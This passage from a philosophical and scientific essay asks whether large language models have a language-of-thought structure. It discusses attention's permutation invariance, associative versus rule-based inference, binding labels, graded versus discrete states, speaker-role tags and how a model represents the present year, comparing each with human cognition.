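Butlin and colleagues suggest that the true workspace might contain one representation for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on. This would add the missing information, but a language of thought needs the same symbol for the dog in both roles. Researchers would therefore have to find a part that the two representations share and show that the model uses it.

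### Representing structure without having it

The philosopher Colin Klein argues most directly against the comparison. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary in *Intro to the Symposium*, he holds that language models can represent complex structures, such as causes in the world or the grammar of a sentence, but do so in formats that are very simple compared with ours. Similarly, the sentence "This tree has three branches" represents something with branches but has no branches itself.

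Part of the argument, according to Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, rests on *permutation invariance*, which means that changing the order of the inputs doesn't change the result. An attention head computes

output = Σ aᵢ vᵢ,

where *vᵢ* is the value vector of token *i* and *aᵢ* is the proportion of attention it receives. A sum is the same in any order. If someone shuffled the stored vectors without changing what each contains, the head would return the same output.

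Suppose each word of "Novak owes Marta" is written on a card. When the cards are laid out in a row, their arrangement shows who owes whom. The cards can carry the same information in a bag if each has its position written on it, but then the order is part of what the cards represent rather than how they are arranged. Attention works more like the bag, because the model has to encode a word's position in the vectors themselves.

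Klein (2025) argues in *What Do Language Models Model?* that people process language in "supralinear" formats, while the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, supports linear ones at best. Roughly, a linear format puts items in a row, while a supralinear one, such as a tree, lets a phrase contain other phrases. Klein concludes that language models are models of the texts they learned from and not of human abilities, though he doesn't think this makes them unimpressive. A description of one of his talks at the Australian National University adds that transformers may be useful for so many purposes because they have so little structure built in. This raises the question of what advantage structured representations would have.

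The permutation invariance of attention doesn't by itself show that language models lack the structure of a language of thought. A model that generates text can use only earlier tokens at each step, so order affects which vectors enter the sum. More importantly, Smolensky's tensor products are also sums whose terms can be reordered without changing the result, yet they distinguish "Novak owes Marta" from "Marta owes Novak". Smolensky and Fodor already disagreed about whether structure that can be recovered from a sum counts as structure, and permutation invariance doesn't resolve their disagreement.

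Mallory offers another reply in *Representation in LLMs*, that a model contains several kinds of representation in several formats. Some are arbitrary labels, such as the numbers that stand for tokens. In others, relations between internal states correspond to relations between the things they represent. The grid that Dai and colleagues found, with people along one side and relations along the other, seems to be the second kind. If Mallory is right, we can't infer from a simple format in one part of the network what formats the rest can support.

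Klein's claim about humans also needs support from the psychological evidence, which shows that people process nested phrases but not how their neurons are arranged to do it. A brain might also store structure in a simple format. Klein's distinction is a good one, but so far the difference it draws between models and brains rests on argument rather than measurement.

### Could a model think only by association?

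Even a system with structured representations might not reason with them. Someone might have the thoughts "If the roof leaks, the tenant can complain" and "The roof leaks", and then think "The tenant can complain" only because the three often occur together. To count as inference, on one account that Gottlieb and colleagues discuss, the step has to follow a rule that depends on the form of the thoughts:

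F(X)
If F(X), then G(X)
Therefore G(X)

The rule doesn't have to be a good one, because a system that consistently followed a fallacy would still be making inferences. Gottlieb and colleagues use this point against an argument that models don't think because they aren't rational.

They propose that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by association. Their test for whether a step from one thought to another is associative is how it can be changed. Someone who was sick after eating poisoned fish may keep feeling sick at the smell, even after learning that the poison was to blame. Reasons don't break this association, but it can be broken through *extinction*, which is repeated experience of the smell without the sickness, or *counterconditioning*, which attaches an opposite value to the smell. They conclude that a step is probably associative if these are the only ways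 to change it directly.

They then go through four ways of changing what a model does.

- Training on more text works like extinction. A model that always continued "sleep" with "furiously" would stop after reading many sentences in which the two don't occur together.
- Fine-tuning on people's ratings works like counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a response such as "that's a stupid question".
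- Changing a setting such as the temperature, which makes word choice more or less random, doesn't act on any particular step.
- Conversation seems to supply reasons, but the model's weights don't change during it. Gottlieb and colleagues hold that a model's beliefs, if it has any, would be in its weights, so nothing a user writes could become a belief on which the model acts.

The last step is the weakest. Suppose Marta corrects herself and writes that Mr Novak promised to repay her in June, and the model then changes its calculation of how long the debt is overdue. The model seems to be responding to a reason. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that learning from a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning, especially if it involves rules. They exclude this kind of learning because they take beliefs to be standing states stored in the weights. But they also count momentary judgements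 as thoughts, and a model could have those in its activations. A patient with severe amnesia may follow an argument for several minutes and keep no lasting trace of it, but we wouldn't say the patient had only been associating.

Describing how a model was trained also does not settle what it learned. A pupil who is rewarded for right answers can learn long division, and then follows a rule. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited a model's links between years and tenses through training that can be described as associative, but the edits also changed the tense the model paired with about 40 other years.

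Gottlieb and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 that found no variable binding and only limited recombination in transformers. Other researchers have since traced binding labels through interventions, which is evidence against generalizing the first finding. Recombination is still limited, since models still fail on long lists and unfamiliar cases.

### Beliefs and understanding need not be sentences

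In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models plausibly satisfy several theories of what makes an internal state a representation. Some of these theories require the state to carry information, some require it to have the right function, and others require its structure to match something in the world. They are more cautious about whether models have beliefs and desires, which also require a disposition to act. Models that play games behave in ways that suggest detailed plans, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't regard this as decisive, because it is unclear whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by goals.

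In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Beckmann and Queloz describe three levels of understanding in reply to the view that models only match statistical patterns of words. At the first level, a model has a feature that connects the different ways one thing can appear. At the second, it connects such features to represent facts, and updates these representations when the facts change. At the third, a compact mechanism replaces a collection of memorised facts. They add that models often run several mechanisms in parallel for one task, which makes their understanding very different from ours.

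Someone could accept both accounts and still deny that models have a language of thought. A belief might be stored in something like a map, or it might consist in a pattern of behaviour, as Dennett thought. So evidence that a model represents Mr Novak as owing money doesn't show that it has a symbol for OWES.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn against inferring beliefs from internal states at all. They consider the methods that match directions in a network to beliefs or desires too fragile, and want researchers to start from behaviour. For speakers and dates, this advice is only partly right. Researchers learned from behaviour that the year a model states can differ from the year its verbs imply, but they needed interventions to learn that they could change each year separately.

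### Discrete symbols or graded directions

A symbol of Mentalese is either present or absent, whereas a direction in a network can be active to any degree. When Feng and Steinhardt mixed two people's binding labels, the model gradually lost the ability to tell the people apart as the labels became more alike. Mentalese symbols for two people, such as NOVAK and MARTA, should not become gradually harder to distinguish in this way.

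Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may behave like a set of symbols because its activations are "spiky", meaning usually near zero and occasionally very large. One would expect spikiness in a continuous system that imitates all-or-none symbols, but it mainly shows that the activations are rare. The usual measure of spikiness, excess kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. A hypothetical feature that is 0 at 99% of tokens and exactly 1 at the rest scores 95. A graded feature that is 0 just as often but otherwise takes any strength between 0 and 1 scores higher, at about 175.

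A later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues is better evidence. When they gave the model ambiguous evidence, its early layers represented the ambiguity, but the J-space soon settled on one possibility. In people, a similar sudden change accompanies awareness of a faint stimulus. Dehaene and Naccache want to see whether the model's representations also switch on abruptly as an image gradually becomes clearer.

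Measurements show that a language model's states are graded. This mostly fails to distinguish models from brains, because neurons are graded too, as are the voltages in a computer running an ordinary symbolic program. The more relevant question is whether later processing treats the states as discrete. There is some evidence that it does in both models and brains, but no proof in either that the discrete states are symbols of a language.

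### Recombined parts or pointers

The models that Prakash and colleagues studied worked out what Carla believes is in the cup by matching a pointer to an address and fetching the word "coffee". A system that looks things up this way can still be putting a thought together, because pointers are one of the standard ways that conventional symbolic programs build structured expressions. For example, a program can store OWES(NOVAK, MARTA) as three memory cells that contain the addresses of other cells, with no row of symbols anywhere in the machine.

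Fodor required that the parts of a thought occur whenever the thought does. In a model, the labels for Ben, June and the closed shop exist at the same time, in the keys and values stored at different tokens. It depends on how one counts thoughts whether these labels make up one thought while they are apart or only after attention has brought them together, and no experiment is likely to settle that. The brain evidence doesn't offer a clear contrast either, since separate regions carried who acted and who was acted on.

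Language models confuse the middle items of a long list, and when they track the contents of several boxes, removing an object from one can suppress it in the others. A computer's pointers don't interfere with one another like this. But people's memories do, and Dehaene and Naccache give the usual estimate of human working memory as only three or four items. Unreliable binding therefore doesn't distinguish models from brains. A failure to represent one claim inside another might distinguish them, if people could manage several levels and models only one. The experiments on pointers haven't tested this.

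### One "now" or two present years

The two present years that van Adrichem and colleagues could change independently are the clearest evidence against one reusable "now".

After the swap from Spanish to French, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named one language but kept writing in another, just as smaller models named one year but used verbs that fitted another. This suggests that, in both cases, answering a question may depend on a state that many processes share, while routine text continues from more specialised states. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used different models and nobody has swapped the present year in the J-space. If it is right, such a swap should change the stated year, a person's age and the length of an overdue debt, but not the verb after "In 2010 there".

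If that explanation is right, brains have the same kind of split. Dehaene and Naccache mention visual illusions that change what people see and report but not how they reach for the object. They also mention choice blindness, in which people don't notice that an experimenter has swapped the photograph they chose for another, and then explain why they preferred the new one. In January, many people write the previous year on forms, although they would give the right year if asked.

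The discrepancy seems larger in models than in people. People keep writing the old year for a few weeks, whereas the smallest model's verb tenses still fit a date near the 2020s even when its prompt named 1988. But nobody has tested whether a healthy person's tenses and stated year depend on one state in the brain, and the amnesic sailor is only a single case. We are therefore only assuming that brains lack the split measured in models.

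### A label for the source or a guess from style

Role probes gave nearly the same reading for a user's question when researchers put it inside a tool's tags. People usually have to infer the source of a remembered claim too, so models and people differ little for claims that people recall later. The difference would seem serious if one expected the brain to attach a speaker's name to each claim.

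The comparison may break down for live speech. If Mr Novak reads Marta's letter aloud, a listener can see and hear that the voice is his although the words are hers. A language model receives information about both the speaker and the author as text, so a change in style can outweigh the tag that names the speaker. This argument rests on how people and models receive language, and nobody has measured human and model errors on the same conflicting cues.

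Models have better information than people in one respect, because the role tags remain in the text and later tokens can attend to them, whereas a listener may permanently forget how a voice sounded. Some evidence also suggests that training gives a model an internal state that represents whose voice it is using. Anthropic reports that when Claude plays another character, the words "fictional" and "disclaimer" become active in its J-space at the start of each turn. These words could mark the turn as someone else's voice, or they could reflect the warnings that often accompany fiction.

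### A lasting record or recall at each token

Language models seem to retrieve information about a speaker from the earlier text when it is needed, whereas people appear to keep an impression of the person they are talking to. Researchers have measured this retrieval in only a few models, and their probes could have missed a lasting record of the speaker.

Neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain has to keep such an impression constantly active. In "Synaptic Theory of Working Memory" (2008), Gianluigi Mongillo, Omri Barak and Misha Tsodyks proposed that the brain can hold an item briefly in temporarily strengthened connections, with little firing, and reactivate it later. This is closer to a model's stored keys and values than to a steady signal. We don't know whether our impression of a friend's worry stays active while we listen to them order coffee, and the question is just as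 open for a model's representation of Marta's worry.

The workspace may help a model bridge such gaps. At Dehaene and Naccache's suggestion, the Anthropic team gave a model sequences in which the first word determined the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent. The model may have kept "violin" active through the intervening words, or it may have needed the J-space to retrieve it at the end.

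A model's computations while reading a person's words aren't always about that person. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of medicine without seeming to realise the danger, the base model's J-space contained information about the user. After further training, the words "WARNING" and "dangerous" became active at the same place, which looks more like the Assistant's reaction.

A firmer difference appears after the conversation ends. The conversation changes a person's brain, so Marta may distrust landlords for years, but it leaves a model's weights unchanged. Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to the next prompt, but the model then reads about Marta as it would read about anyone else. This difference follows from how the systems are built and doesn't depend on what a probe can find.

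### Where the present comes from

People rely on calendars and memory to know what year it is, which is similar to a model reading a date line. So although people seem to have direct access to the present and a model has to infer it from text, for the calendar year this difference is much smaller than it looks.

Dehaene and Naccache argue that a model's sense of time must still be very different, because all earlier tokens are equally available to its attention. "Equally" is too strong, since thousands of irrelevant words between two linked items weakened a model's ability to connect them. But the general point holds, because position in a text measures how many tokens have passed, and that number doesn't increase during a pause.

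Suppose Marta leaves her conversation in March 2026 and returns three months later to ask, "How long has he owed me the money now?" Even without a calendar, she would notice that the weather is warmer. If the chat software adds no new date, the model receives the same tokens as it would have received a minute after her last message. Its activations must therefore be the same, apart from rounding errors, so it will give the same range of answers in June as in March.
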